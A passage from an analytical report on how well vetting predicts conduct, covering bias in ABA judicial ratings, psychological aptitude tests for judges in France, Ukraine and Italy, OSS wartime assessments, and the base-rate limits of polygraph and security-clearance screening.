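In *How Judicial Qualification Ratings May Disadvantage Minority and Female Candidates* (2014), the political scientist Maya Sen compared the ABA ratings of nominees with similar education, experience and party. Her data covered 1,770 nominations to federal trial courts between 1960 and 2012. Black nominees were 42 percentage points less likely than comparable white nominees to be highly rated, according to JBHE's *Do American Bar Association Ratings Serve to Unfairly Exclude Blacks* (2014). Women were 19 points less likely than comparable men to be highly rated, according to WIA Report's *Do American Bar Association Ratings Serve to Unfairly Exclude Women*. Nominees rated "not qualified" were 35 points less likely to win confirmation.

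The ratings did not predict how often appeals courts later reversed the judges' decisions.

Sen told a student newspaper that the matched groups might differ in ways her data missed, and that subjective words such as "temperament" and "integrity" might also explain the gap (Campus Times' *Study by UR professor suggests prejudice in ABA ratings* (2014)). Either is possible, but a hidden difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of 42 points. *How Minority Judicial Candidates Have Changed* (2014), Sen's follow-up, found that minority candidates' credentials had changed over time but the gap had not. This counts against the explanation that the gap reflects an earlier era, when minority lawyers had fewer chances to build a strong record.

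Reversal rates are a poor measure of judges because trial courts make the final decision in more than 80% of cases and appeals judges have biases of their own. In *Is Justice Really Blind?* (2014), Sen found that appeals courts overturned Black trial judges up to ten percentage points more often than white ones, after allowing for experience, education and ABA rating. But if the ABA also rates Black nominees lower, this bias would tend to make low-rated judges look worse on appeal even if the ratings measured nothing. It therefore doesn't easily explain why Sen found no link between ratings and reversal.

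Two other problems make the result weaker evidence against the ratings. Since nearly all sitting judges were rated at least "qualified", Sen was mostly comparing good ratings with better ones, and this narrow range may have hidden a real link. So few people rated "not qualified" have become judges that there is little evidence on whether the ABA is right to reject them. The rating also combines three qualities, and a calm judge may be reversed as often as an irritable one because reversal depends mainly on law.

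The ratings also favor Democratic presidents' nominees, at least for appeals courts. Lindgren (2001), in *Examining the American Bar Association's Ratings of Nominees*, studied 108 confirmed appeals judges. Among those without judicial experience, George H. W. Bush's nominees had lower ratings than Bill Clinton's, while those with experience fared about equally. Lott (2013), in *ABA ratings*, also found lower ratings for Republican nominees to appeals courts, but no similar bias for trial courts. Sieja (2023), in *How You Rate Depends on Who Investigates*, links the partisan bias to the characteristics of individual evaluators. These findings partly support Bondi's complaint, but cutting off interviews does not correct an evaluator's bias and leaves the evaluator with less evidence to counter it.

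### Judges' dispositions and their decisions

*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews evidence that judges' decisions depend in many ways on who the judge is. Some immigration judges grant asylum in a high percentage of cases and others almost never do, so the outcome depends partly on which judge an applicant is randomly assigned. Democratic appointees are more likely than Republican ones to find violations of the Voting Rights Act. In cases about gender, judges with a daughter are 7% more likely than those without one to vote for a female plaintiff, but having a daughter makes no difference in other cases. The effect of judges' politics is less consistent in trial courts than in the highest courts.

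One judge can also influence how the others vote. Having a female judge on a three-judge appeals panel makes women who sue for sex discrimination more likely to win, even though her two colleagues could outvote her. So, as with juries, a selector who adds one member with a known leaning may gain more than one vote for that leaning.

Matthew Hall's research on personality also concerns how judges lean. *What Justices Want* (2018) used software to estimate Supreme Court justices' scores on the five broad personality traits from the language of their opinions, then used the scores to explain choices such as which cases they voted to hear and when they wrote separately. The justices didn't know their personalities would be measured this way, so they had no reason to fake their scores, although the scores may partly reflect the law clerks who helped draft the opinions. The estimates can help to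 explain why justices choose differently, but they can't show who chooses well because there is no agreed way to tell which Supreme Court decisions are correct.

Experiments can test judges on questions with known answers. In a study reported in 2007, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave Florida trial judges a three-question reflection test. One question says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asks the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the correct answer is five. The judges averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, well below the forecasting volunteers' score on a similar test.

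Legal training does not remove such errors. Vidmar describes experiments in which judges were influenced by evidence they were legally required to disregard, such as an alleged rape victim's sexual history, although they did ignore evidence from an illegal search or an improper confession. In another experiment, 380 Florida judges decided whether to admit expert testimony about research, and flaws in the research did not affect their decisions. These cases were hypothetical, and a real trial has lawyers who point out such problems.

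The experiments compare groups of judges under different conditions, so they show which mistakes judges tend to make but not which judges avoid them. A researcher could measure judges' temperament first and then see who disregards the inadmissible evidence. This would test whether temperament predicts accuracy, rather than how judges lean or behave, without affecting any real case.

Vidmar also cautions that precedent and statutes often override a judge's disposition, because a judge who strays too far from them can expect to be reversed. This fits Maroney's point about outside constraints. A new oversight body has few precedents and often no appeals court above it, so temperament may influence its members' decisions more than it influences a judge's.

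### The Kavanaugh hearings

Opponents of a nominee have long used temperament as a respectable way to object on other grounds. Before Louis Brandeis joined the Supreme Court in 1916, prominent Bostonians, including the president of Harvard, signed a petition attacking his temperament. Maroney thinks their likely motives were ideology, politics and anti-Semitism.

The largest modern dispute was over Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the same court in 2018. The ABA had given Kavanaugh its highest rating after hearing from almost 500 people. On 27 September he testified in response to an accusation of sexual assault, which he denied.

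More than 2,400 law professors signed a letter opposing Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court. His critics argued that his anger, discourtesy and partisanship at the hearing showed that he was unfit, because a judge has to stay fair and polite under pressure. He and his supporters responded in the press. His supporters argued that his anger was a normal response from someone who believed he had been falsely accused, and pointed to his twelve years on an appeals court without a single complaint about his temperament.

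Kavanaugh's twelve years on the bench should count for more as evidence of his conduct than one afternoon, especially since he spent that afternoon defending himself and not judging anyone. Critics could reply, based on Maroney's theory, that temperament shows most under stress and that a Supreme Court justice works under fewer constraints than an appeals judge. But their accusation of partisanship was about his political leaning, and a long record of courtesy does not answer it. The two sides were partly using "temperament" to mean different things. Maroney notes that a cynic could have predicted most people's view of Kavanaugh's temperament from whether they shared his ideology.

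Politicians have treated the ABA's ratings in much the same way. During the hearings Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, called the association "the gold standard", and Grassley had cited its rating of Neil Gorsuch the year before. In 2026 Grassley said he hoped Lane would wear her "not qualified" rating "as a badge of honor" (ABA Journal's *Trump judicial pick, rated unqualified by the ABA, advances in Senate*). Democrats now defend the process, but in 2010 their Senate leader, Harry Reid, publicly criticized the committee after some of its members rated one of Barack Obama's nominees "not qualified".

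## Psychological tests for judges in France, Ukraine and Italy

The ABA can ask lawyers and judges about a nominee because American judges usually reach the bench after years of legal practice. In France and Italy, most judges and prosecutors enter the profession through a competitive examination, before many colleagues have seen them work. Some countries that recruit this way have tried psychological tests instead of asking colleagues.

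### How common the tests are

In 2024 the International Association of Judges, a federation of 92 national associations, asked its members whether their countries gave judicial candidates psychological tests, how much the results counted, and whether judges were tested again later in their careers. Giacomo Oberto, the federation's secretary general, reports in *Questionario sull’utilizzo di test psicoattitudinali per Magistrati* (2024) that 56 associations replied and that 30 of them said their countries tested candidates.

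The figure of 30 is rough because it includes Italy, which had not yet begun testing, and because the question covered anything "similar" to a psychological test. Finland's association answered yes, but Negri's *On tests for magistrates the Csm move* describes a comparison by Italy's judicial council that lists Finland among the countries that test judges only for promotion or senior posts.

In 24 countries the result makes up 20% to 30% of a candidate's overall assessment on average, with extremes of 10% and 50%. Elsewhere it can decide the matter:

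| Effect of a bad result | Countries |
|---|---|
| Excludes the candidate | Croatia, Peru, Portugal, Slovakia, Tunisia |
| Keeps the candidate from the interview with the selectors | Kazakhstan |
| Selectors may take it into account | Brazil, and France until 2017 |
| Informs an interview, which can exclude the candidate | Italy, from 2028 |

Austria adopted the tests after a violent incident involving a judge with an evident mental disorder. Norway and Sweden test only judges who apply for leadership posts. Peru retests all its judges every seven years. Germany's association firmly rejects retesting for its own country because a government could use it to get rid of "inconvenient" judges. Testing only at entry avoids that danger because candidates have not yet made rulings that a government could punish them for.

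The federation did not ask whether judges who had done well on the tests went on to judge well.

### France after the Outreau case

In 2001 children in the French town of Outreau described sexual abuse, and prosecutors charged a large group of adults. An investigating judge new to the profession had some of them detained for years before trial. In 2005 an appeal court in Paris acquitted every defendant whose case it heard. Critics called the investigating judge unprepared and immature, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2006 found serious errors in the investigation and the handling of evidence.

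The French government responded with reforms that included personality tests for future judges. From 2009, applicants to the national school for judges and prosecutors answered 240 questions in three hours, then spent half an hour with a psychologist and a magistrate. Romboli (2025), in *L’accesso alla magistratura ordinaria nei principi costituzionali e nelle recenti riforme*, explains that the examiners received the result as extra information before the final oral exam, and that a bad result did not automatically exclude an applicant. France's highest administrative court upheld the scheme in 2010.

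The government abolished the test in May 2017. The judges' unions had opposed it together. One called it a "false good idea" and argued that psychological problems would show up during training anyway, and another thought that it could spread stereotypes. Roberto Romboli, an Italian constitutional lawyer, gives three reasons for the abolition:

- The results did not help the examiners choose.
- The test had no solid basis in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits.
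- Selectors could have used it to reject unwelcome candidates behind a scientific front.

The closest thing to an official evaluation is a report that a working group chaired by senior judges delivered in October 2016. According to the Syndicat de la Magistrature, one of the unions that had campaigned against the test, the group found that the test had a dangerous appearance of being scientific and did nothing to improve recruitment. Romboli relies on the union's summary, and Oberto speaks for judges' associations. Most of this history therefore comes from one side of the dispute, though that side may be right.

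Nobody appears to have compared candidates' test results with their later work, and Romboli and Oberto mention no such study. France was unusually well placed to do this because a bad result did not exclude anyone by itself. Some people with bad results probably became judges, and the school could have checked whether they later drew more complaints than their classmates. A country that rejects everyone who fails cannot make this comparison.

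The union also argued that the test addressed the wrong problem, and that politicians had blamed Outreau on the personalities of young judges while neglecting the rules on pretrial detention. The inquiry's findings give this some support, since errors in weighing evidence can come from poor training or a lack of checks as easily as from temperament. But France didn't give up on assessing character. Oberto notes that a psychologist still takes part in recruiting judges, a role he thinks deserves closer study.

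### Ukraine's loyalty test

Ukraine rebuilt its courts after the 2014 revolution, partly to remove corrupt judges. In 2017 it filled a new Supreme Court through an open competition that included psychological tests, one of which was a "loyalty test". According to a report Oberto quotes from the De Jure Foundation, a Ukrainian organization that monitors judicial reform, the test was meant to assess a person's "honesty, decency, and reliability (loyalty)" and their readiness to follow social, moral and organizational rules. Its designers intended it for choosing and evaluating employees in firms of any kind.

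Loyalty here means roughly what employers look for with an integrity test, which is less troubling than the name suggests, and honesty was an obvious thing to look for in a court system with a reputation for bribery. The problem is using such a test on judges. An employer wants staff who follow the organization's norms, but a Supreme Court judge may have to rule against the government, or report a colleague in a court whose own norms are corrupt. A test that rewards conformity could count against a candidate willing to do either, and a corrupt candidate has every reason to give answers that look honest.

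Gerhard Reissner, an expert who assessed the Ukrainian reforms for the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, wrote that such tests are rare in Europe. He wrote that selectors who want to test for characteristics other than mental illness must first agree on which ones they want, and that "an agreement on a particular desired profile needs consensus in the society." Ukraine was in the middle of a bitter dispute about its judges and had no such consensus. The passages Oberto quotes concern what the tests were supposed to measure, and he cites no study of how judges chosen with the help of the tests later decided cases.

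Ideological use is a greater worry in Uzbekistan. Oberto quotes an account of the country's recent reforms in which psychologists use tests and interviews to advise on "the worldview of judges" as well as on any tendency to alcoholism or corruption. A government that assesses judges' worldviews can easily treat disagreement as a character defect.

### Italy's 2024 decree

Italians have argued about testing judges for decades. Licio Gelli, the head of the secret Masonic lodge P2, included psychological tests in a subversive program that also sought to rein in the courts. In 2003 the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, who was facing prosecution, said that judges were "mentally disturbed". His government's judicial reform required a psychological interview, but a later government removed the requirement. This history explains why many judges distrust the motives of anyone who proposes a test,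 though it isn't evidence of whether one would work.

The government brought the idea back in a decree of 28 March 2024, which applies to judges and prosecutors in the ordinary courts but not to those in administrative, tax, audit or military courts. According to L'Unione Sarda's *Psycho-aptitude tests for magistrates*, it took the tests for police officers as its model. The scheme covers competitions that the ministry announces after 31 December 2025, as Spina, in *Concorso in magistratura e valutazione psicoattitudinale*, explains. It works as follows:

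1. Candidates sit three written papers, in civil, criminal and administrative law.
2. Those who pass take a written psychological test. Its only purpose is to prepare the interview, so nobody fails at this stage.
3. The chair of the examining board leads the interview, with help from a psychologist. It takes place in front of the same board that examines the candidate orally on 17 legal subjects.
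4. The board decides together whether the candidate shows any "condition of unsuitability". If it thinks so, it records only the words "not suitable", the formula it also uses for a candidate who fails the foreign language test.

The Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), the council that appoints, promotes and disciplines Italian judges and prosecutors, had to define the conditions of unsuitability and choose the tests. Its members, two thirds of whom judges and prosecutors elect from among themselves, had no chance to object beforehand. The justice minister, Carlo Nordio, asked for the council's opinion on a draft that did not mention tests, and the government added them afterwards. An open letter signed by 414 magistrates called the idea useless, harmful and offensive, among other things. (The government also wanted to choose the council's members by lot, in a separate reform.)

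Romboli was a lay member of the council, linked to the opposition Democratic Party, and worked on the proposal in committee. In his statement to the other members, *La circolare del CSM sui test psicoattitudinali* (Romboli, 2025), he reported several criticisms from the psychologists the committee had consulted. They thought the candidate should talk to the psychologist alone, not in front of a panel of lawyers. They also thought the test came at the wrong time. Many would have put it before the written papers, to reduce the number of candidates, or after the new judges' traineeship, when supervisors have watched them work.

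The second option fits the evidence on hiring, since a traineeship is a long work sample. Spain already does something similar. It gives no test, but its judicial school can report problems that appear during training. Benin tests trainees at the end of their initial training.

The timing also limits what the Italian screen can achieve, because candidates who pass the written papers are almost guaranteed a post. In several competitions, fewer candidates have passed than there were posts to fill. The board can therefore only screen out the worst temperaments, not select the best. Romboli predicted that the screen would reject very few people, perhaps nobody. If it rejected the lowest 1% with an *r* of 0.2, the same arithmetic as for hiring shows that the average judgment of new judges would rise by about 0.005 standard deviations, so the screen could be worth the effort only if it prevented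 a rare disaster.

### Aptitude or diagnosis

The experts distinguished sharply between diagnostic and aptitude tests. Diagnostic tests screen for mental illness, such as depression, schizophrenia or delusions. Aptitude tests assess abilities and dispositions that a job requires, such as emotional control, balance, an open mind and the ability to handle stress. The decree mentions aptitude, but soon after the government approved it, Nordio and others in the governing coalition referred to the Minnesota test, a long questionnaire that the experts classed as diagnostic.

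The two kinds of test suit different aims. The decree asks the board to check for the "absence of conditions of unsuitability", and Romboli reads the double negative as a sign that rejections should be exceptional. Testing for mental illness would fit that aim fairly well, since most people have no such illness. But everyone has some degree of stress tolerance and open-mindedness, so the board must decide how little is too little, and two boards may set different thresholds.

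In October 2025 the council proposed a purpose-built test, which four psychology professors would help develop and validate. After 19 hearings, mostly with academics, it favored testing the specific cognitive abilities judges need. It wanted to rule out personality tests because they predict poorly and candidates can fake them, a view that most research on hiring supports.

The criteria the council finally approved are harder to reconcile with that position. They cover five areas: cognitive, emotional, relational, ethical and organizational. *Il Csm svuota i test psicologici alle toghe* (2026), in the conservative newspaper il Giornale, lists some of the shortcomings the board will look for, including deficiencies in emotional balance, empathy, fair and independent judgment, listening and self-control. All of these are close to what Maroney or the ABA would call temperament. A test could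 measure some of them without a questionnaire, for example by having candidates respond to an angry witness on video, but the council has left the content of the tests to a commission of professors.

### The council's vote

The council approved the criteria on 16 September 2026, after eighteen months of work and after sending the proposal back once for rewriting. Six members abstained. Three, nominated by the governing parties, wanted a tougher test. Two of these, Isabella Bertolini and Claudia Eccher, said the council had betrayed the government's intentions by assessing aptitude instead of looking for psychiatric disorders, and by delaying the first use to the spring of 2028. The other three abstained for the opposite reason. Romboli doubted that the scheme was constitutional, and a judge from the left-leaning group Magistratura democratica called it part of a plan, dating back to P2, to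 tame the judiciary.

The council has the better argument against Bertolini and Eccher on the text of the decree, because the government chose the word "aptitude" and left the criteria to the council. But they are right that the council diluted what Nordio had seemed to want. il Giornale's *Test psicoattitudinali per i magistrati, il Csm verso il via libera* (2026) quotes the resolution's statement that the assessment does not aim to identify illnesses or make diagnoses. It also reports that the professors asked for a trial with volunteers first, to find faults in the tests and settle the questions.

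*Dai sogni di Berlusconi e Gelli alla realtà* (Frosina, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the ministry announced a competition for 300 posts, the first to include the psychological assessment. Candidates are applying before anyone has written the test that could exclude them.

### For and against

Supporters argue that judges and prosecutors can take away a person's liberty, and that examinations in civil and criminal law do not show how they will use this power. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Test psicologici ai giudici, torna l'idea del Cavaliere* argues that other sensitive professions accept checks on emotional stability without taking offence. Nordio points out that police officers who investigate crimes take such a test, so the prosecutors who direct them could take one too. *Test psicoattitudinali per i magistrati* (2026), in the right-wing newspaper Secolo d'Italia, presents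 the tests as a protection for citizens. A network of European judicial councils has said that such tests do not conflict with judicial independence.

The premise about power is right, but the conclusion depends on whether the test can identify people who would misuse that power. The comparison with the police helps only if someone has shown that police tests work. Romboli's objection that teachers and doctors take no such test is equally weak, because a society could reasonably test them too.

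Giuseppe Santalucia, then president of the national association of magistrates, thought the real aim was to make the public believe that judges need psychological supervision. Romboli agrees, and recalls that Nordio, speaking of a magistrate who had criticized the government, said that in any other country someone would have called the nurses. Romboli accepts that some judges have psychological problems, as some professors do, but argues that the disciplinary system and the regular reviews of judges' work already deal with them.

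Romboli's larger fear is that a test of vague personality traits could in time be used to keep out nonconformists. In April 2024, a group of psychiatrists and psychologists from the Italian Psychoanalytic Society argued that no competent specialist could claim to identify people psychologically fit to judge. Without a scientific basis, they said, the experts on a screening panel would drift toward the answers wanted by the politicians who appointed them.

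Their first claim is too strong, since hiring research shows that tests can predict some aspects of job performance. The second is a fair warning, and the language of the debate shows how it could come true. The title *Fuori i “narcisi”, i “rigidi” e i “protagonisti”* (Frosina, July 2026) presents the scheme as a way to keep out narcissists, attention-seekers and the "rigid". "Rigid" could describe a judge who clings to a first theory of the case or one who refuses to give in when a minister complains. The ethical area is the most vulnerable to this problem, as "freedom from bias" is in the ABA's list.

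The Italian government would find it hard to use the test this way at present, because the council sets the criteria, professors write the questions and a board of lawyers makes the decision. Capture is more likely to come from inside the profession. A board made up largely of established magistrates might sincerely see an awkward, combative candidate as lacking in balance, and the judiciary could become more uniform without any politician's involvement. Felice Giuffrè, a lay member who supported the criteria, insists that the test is neither a diagnosis nor an ideological filter. He also points out, according to Studio Cataldi's *Test psicoattitudinali per magistrati*, that the final decision stays with the examining board. That protects candidates from a bad questionnaire, but not from a board with a narrow idea of what a judge should be like.

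### Why secrecy makes the tests hard to check

Oberto points out that privacy prevents anyone from publishing candidates' results, so no one can check how much the tests affected the final decision. He cites the Council of Europe's advisory body of judges, which says the sources used to evaluate judges should be reliable and open to checking.

In Italy, even rejected candidates will not learn why they were rejected. Suppose that 300 candidates reach the interview and three of them are unfit to judge. If the board identifies two of the three and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, it will turn away 17 people, of whom 15 are sound. All 17 will be told only that they are "not suitable". If a sound candidate appeals to a court, there will be no reasoning to challenge or review. Romboli notes that the verdict may also hurt the candidate's chances in other public competitions.

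Romboli also sees a problem with letting candidates enter the competition up to four times. Someone who fails civil law can study harder, but someone rejected for their temperament does not know what to change, and temperament is supposed to be stable anyway. He suggests that the law should either bar such people from returning or, if it accepts that they can change, assess them before the written papers. Returning candidates would at least give the council a check on the boards, because if one board rejects a person and the next accepts them a year later, either the person has changed or one of the boards was wrong.

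Privacy is a good reason to keep test results from newspapers and colleagues, but not from the candidates themselves. It doesn't rule out research either. The council could store appointees' test scores under codes instead of names and let independent researchers compare them with later complaints, disciplinary findings and professional reviews. It could also publish how many people each board rejects, and whether women or candidates from particular regions fail more often.

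Italy will have enough recruits to do this well. With 300 new judges and prosecutors, the margin of error would be about 0.11 either way, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be easy to tell from zero. If the boards reject as few people as Romboli expects, the recruits will have almost the full range of scores, and range restriction would hardly matter. The trial with volunteers can't replace such a study, because it will end before any of them has decided a case under the new scheme. It may also make the test look better than it is, since volunteers with no post at stake have less reason to fake their answers than candidates do.

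## Vetting in intelligence services and the military

Italy could learn whether its test predicts how judges work, but only after they have spent years on the bench. In 1945, American psychologists attempted a similar check for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency that preceded the CIA. They had put 5,391 recruits through staged tasks designed to reveal character, and wanted to know how those who went overseas had performed. The OSS Assessment Staff's *Assessment of Men* (1948) reports the results and calls the final verdict "a question mark".

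### Three days at a country house

Recruits came in groups of about eighteen to Station S, a farm outside Washington, and stayed for three days. Everyone there used a false name and had to protect a cover story. The staff lived with the candidates and scored them on a six-point scale for traits such as emotional stability, leadership, social relations and "effective intelligence". Station W, in the city, assessed each person in one day.

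On the first morning, small groups had to move a log and a rock across a stream, using boards that were too short to reach the other bank. The staff appointed no leader so they could see who took charge and whether the others followed. The fastest group took four minutes, and some groups were still trying after an hour.

Another task appeared to test leadership but mainly tested how well candidates coped with frustration. Candidates had ten minutes to build a large wooden frame, and none ever finished. Two staff members posing as farm workers were there to help. One was sluggish and got in the way, and the other criticized everything, including the candidate's fitness for the job.

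In the stress interview, candidates had twelve minutes to invent an innocent reason for reading secret government files at night. Interrogators then questioned them under a spotlight and challenged any inconsistency. In a friendlier conversation afterward, the staff tried to catch candidates off guard and get them to break their cover.

These tasks were harder to fake than a questionnaire, because candidates had to act and often didn't know what the staff were scoring. But the staff still had to interpret what they saw. They admitted that, in a group discussion of postwar problems, "a stupid liberal seemed more intelligent than a smart reactionary" to some of them.

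### How the recruits turned out

The OSS had no agreed measure of success overseas, since how much damage a saboteur does depends largely on opportunity. The staff therefore collected four kinds of ratings, covering 1,187 people in all:

- Members of the assessment staff went overseas and interviewed people's superiors and colleagues.
- Commanding officers filled in a form about each person who returned home.
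- Psychologists interviewed returning personnel who might take another assignment.
- Returning personnel rated colleagues they had known overseas.

The table gives the correlations between these ratings and the original predictions of how well people would do their jobs.

| Source of the later rating | Station S (three days) | Station W (one day) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff interviews overseas | 0.37 | 0.53 |
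| Returning colleagues | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Commanders' comments | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Interviews on return | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Each figure is based on 53 to 178 people, so the differences between the two stations could be due to chance. Still, two extra days of observation brought no visible gain. The staff's best explanation was that they knew too little about the jobs to use what they had learned about the candidates. Many people also ended up in a different job from the one they were assessed for. Among the 31 people from S who did the intended job and were rated by colleagues, the correlation was 0.39 instead of 0.19.

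The later ratings were poor too. The four kinds correlated only 0.46 to 0.59 with one another, and one commander praised his men so uniformly that his own superior asked why the unit had not achieved more. If about half of the variation in the ratings was noise, the true correlations were about 1.4 times as high as those in the table. But the highest figures come from interviews that the assessment staff conducted. The staff had an interest in the result, although they did not have the original scores with them and rarely knew which candidate they were hearing about.

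The staff's predictions of job performance combined everything they knew about a person. Their scores for separate traits bear more directly on temperament, and these scores were poor predictors. The typical correlation with later ratings of the same trait was 0.32 for effective intelligence, 0.16 for leadership, 0.08 for emotional stability and 0.06 for social relations. The staff had designed the three-day program largely to test the last three.

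Part of the problem was that colleagues overseas used terms differently from the psychologists. Some considered a man emotionally stable if he was a good drinking companion. The staff also suspected they had marked candidates down for childhood troubles that psychologists associated with neurosis, though little was known about how common such troubles were among highly effective people.

The OSS assessors could not check whether their rejections were right, because almost none of the candidates they turned down, about a quarter of the total, went overseas. About 8% of the people they approved at Station S proved unsatisfactory. Nobody can say whether the OSS would have done worse without the assessors, because there was no comparison group of people sent regardless of their assessment.

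The best sign that the program screened out unsuitable people comes from medical records. Of about 20,000 people who served in the OSS, 52 had a mental breakdown serious enough to end their duties. At that rate, about six of the 2,372 people assessed at S would have broken down, but only two did. The staff had rejected one and expressed doubts about the other. This evidence is encouraging but weak. The numbers are small, and most of the people the staff rejected left the OSS, so its records would not show any later breakdowns.

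The assessments could also do harm if misused. In China, the staff assessed thirty officers for a Chinese general. He called the officers together, read out each report while its subject stood at attention, and sent at least one man to a dungeon to reflect on his "bad moral character".

### Looking for ten spies among 10,000 people

The OSS assessors were looking for people who could do a job well. A security service also has to find the people who might betray it, which is much harder because there are so few of them. The best-known tool for this is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. An examiner then judges whether the person is lying.

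The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US Department of Energy, illustrates the difficulty with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that if examiners compared a random spy with a random innocent employee, the spy would look more suspicious 90% of the time. The Council thought this was better than polygraphs can really do. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails:

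1. Of the 10,000 employees, 9,990 are innocent.
2. A sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies, which is 8 people.
3. The same setting fails 16% of the innocent employees, and 0.16 × 9,990 = 1,598.
4. In all, 1,606 people fail. The share of them who are spies is 8 / 1,606, or 0.5%.

A stricter setting fails far fewer innocent people but misses most of the spies:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
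|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy is nearly meaningless when the fault is rare. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was innocent would be right about 99.9% of them.

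The same arithmetic applies to any screen for a rare fault. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of faulty people the screen catches and *f* the share of sound people it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who have the fault is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With the sensitive setting above, that share is 0.5% when one person in 1,000 has the fault, 5% when one in 100 has it and 36% when one in ten has it.

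If forty people apply for a committee and two have a serious fault of character, a screen as good as this hypothetical polygraph would flag about eight people, six of whom would be sound. That might be acceptable if the committee has good candidates to spare and keeps the results confidential. It would be a serious mistake to announce that all eight had failed a test of character.

Polygraph screening is probably less accurate than the Council's estimate, because all 57 studies used for that estimate concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. People in a mock theft know whether they did it, but an employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may be unsure what counts. Anxiety about the test can also look like lying, and the Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups may show the same responses as liars.

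The Council accepted that polygraph tests may deter misconduct and prompt confessions if people believe the tests work, whether or not they do. But officials who share that belief may relax other precautions once everyone has passed. Doctors often use imperfect tests too, but they usually have a better one to confirm a bad result. Security agencies don't, so the Council advised using a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further, if at all.

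Congress told the Energy Department to take the report into account and revise its polygraph program. Six years after the report, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to abolishing it.

### What a security clearance checks

Most Americans with access to government secrets never take a polygraph. They fill in a long questionnaire, investigators check records and may interview people who know them, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance. The federal guidelines that took effect in 2017 list thirteen areas of concern:

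- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference
- personal conduct, sexual behavior and criminal conduct
- money, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, including how serious any misconduct was, how long ago it happened, and whether the person has changed. If they still have doubts, they must refuse clearance.

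Several of these areas overlap with temperament, but the guidelines treat poor judgment as a warning that someone may not protect secrets or follow rules. In this sense, an analyst shows poor judgment by gambling away his savings but not by being certain that Iraq had hidden weapons. A clearance is therefore evidence that a person is probably trustworthy, but it gives an appointing body almost no evidence of how well they will decide.

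Investigators used to repeat their checks every five or ten years, depending on the level of clearance. In 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a valid clearance, killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him after the Navy granted the clearance in 2008. The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records. By late 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled more than three million people.

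Continuous vetting is based on what people do rather than what they say about themselves, and it can detect changes in their lives after they join. But more frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of sound people each month, independently of earlier months, it would flag about 11% of them at least once within a year.

### Does vetting predict betrayal?

Researchers have few cases to work with, and they know only about spies who were caught. Katherine Herbig's studies for the Defense Department list Americans caught spying since 1947. Many had money problems, a grievance against their employer or a recent crisis such as a divorce. These are plausible warning signs, but most people with debts or a divorce never become spies.

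If half of the ten spies in the earlier example were in serious debt, compared with 10% of their colleagues, debt would be a strong risk factor. Yet only five of about 1,000 indebted employees, or 0.5%, would be spies, which is no better than the result from the sensitive polygraph. Combining several warning signs would narrow the search, but researchers would need to know how common each combination is among loyal employees, and a catalogue of spies does not include that information.

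Every spy who held a clearance had passed vetting, so a clean record offers limited reassurance. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. These cases do not show that vetting is useless, because nobody knows how many people it kept out or deterred.

### Leaks and loyalty since 2025

Since 2025 the US government has used these methods more widely against leaks, and in some cases to learn what its employees think. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that officials had asked candidates for intelligence and law enforcement posts about the 2020 election and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that the FBI had asked senior employees in polygraph tests whether they had criticized its director, Kash Patel.

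A failed polygraph is much more likely to be correct when the test is used to find the director's critics than when it is used to find spies, because critics are more common. If half of an agency's senior staff have criticized the director, 83% of those who fail on the sensitive setting will have done so. An agency that acts on the results will lose many of the people most willing to tell the director that he is wrong.

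In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon polygraphed several dozen officials after the press reported secret details of American weapons stockpiles. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that they included some of the most senior commanders, and two of its sources said that nobody had failed the questions about leaking. Loving's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026) put the number from the Joint Staff alone at about 50.

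This is a better use of the polygraph than general screening, because the examiners were asking about a specific event and few people had access to the information. But the fact that all fifty people passed is only weak evidence that none of them was the leaker. If the examiners had used the sensitive setting and everyone was innocent, the chance of all fifty passing would have been about 1 in 6,000. With the strict setting, fifty innocent people would all pass about 82% of the time, but a leaker would also pass four times out of five. Either the examiners demanded very strong signs of lying or they explained away some suspicious results, and both practices could have helped a leaker pass.

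O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on 27 years at the CIA to argue that polygraph tests are more theater than fact. The theater may have been partly intended. *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, 2026) points out that the tests also showed how far the department would go to stop leaks. They may well discourage leaking for a while, but they could also discourage officials from raising legitimate concerns.

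Political views have reportedly also affected military promotions. According to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped four Army officers, two of them Black and two of them women, from becoming one-star generals. An unnamed official told NPR that Hegseth was removing senior officers he considered ideologically incompatible.

### The Army's blind panels

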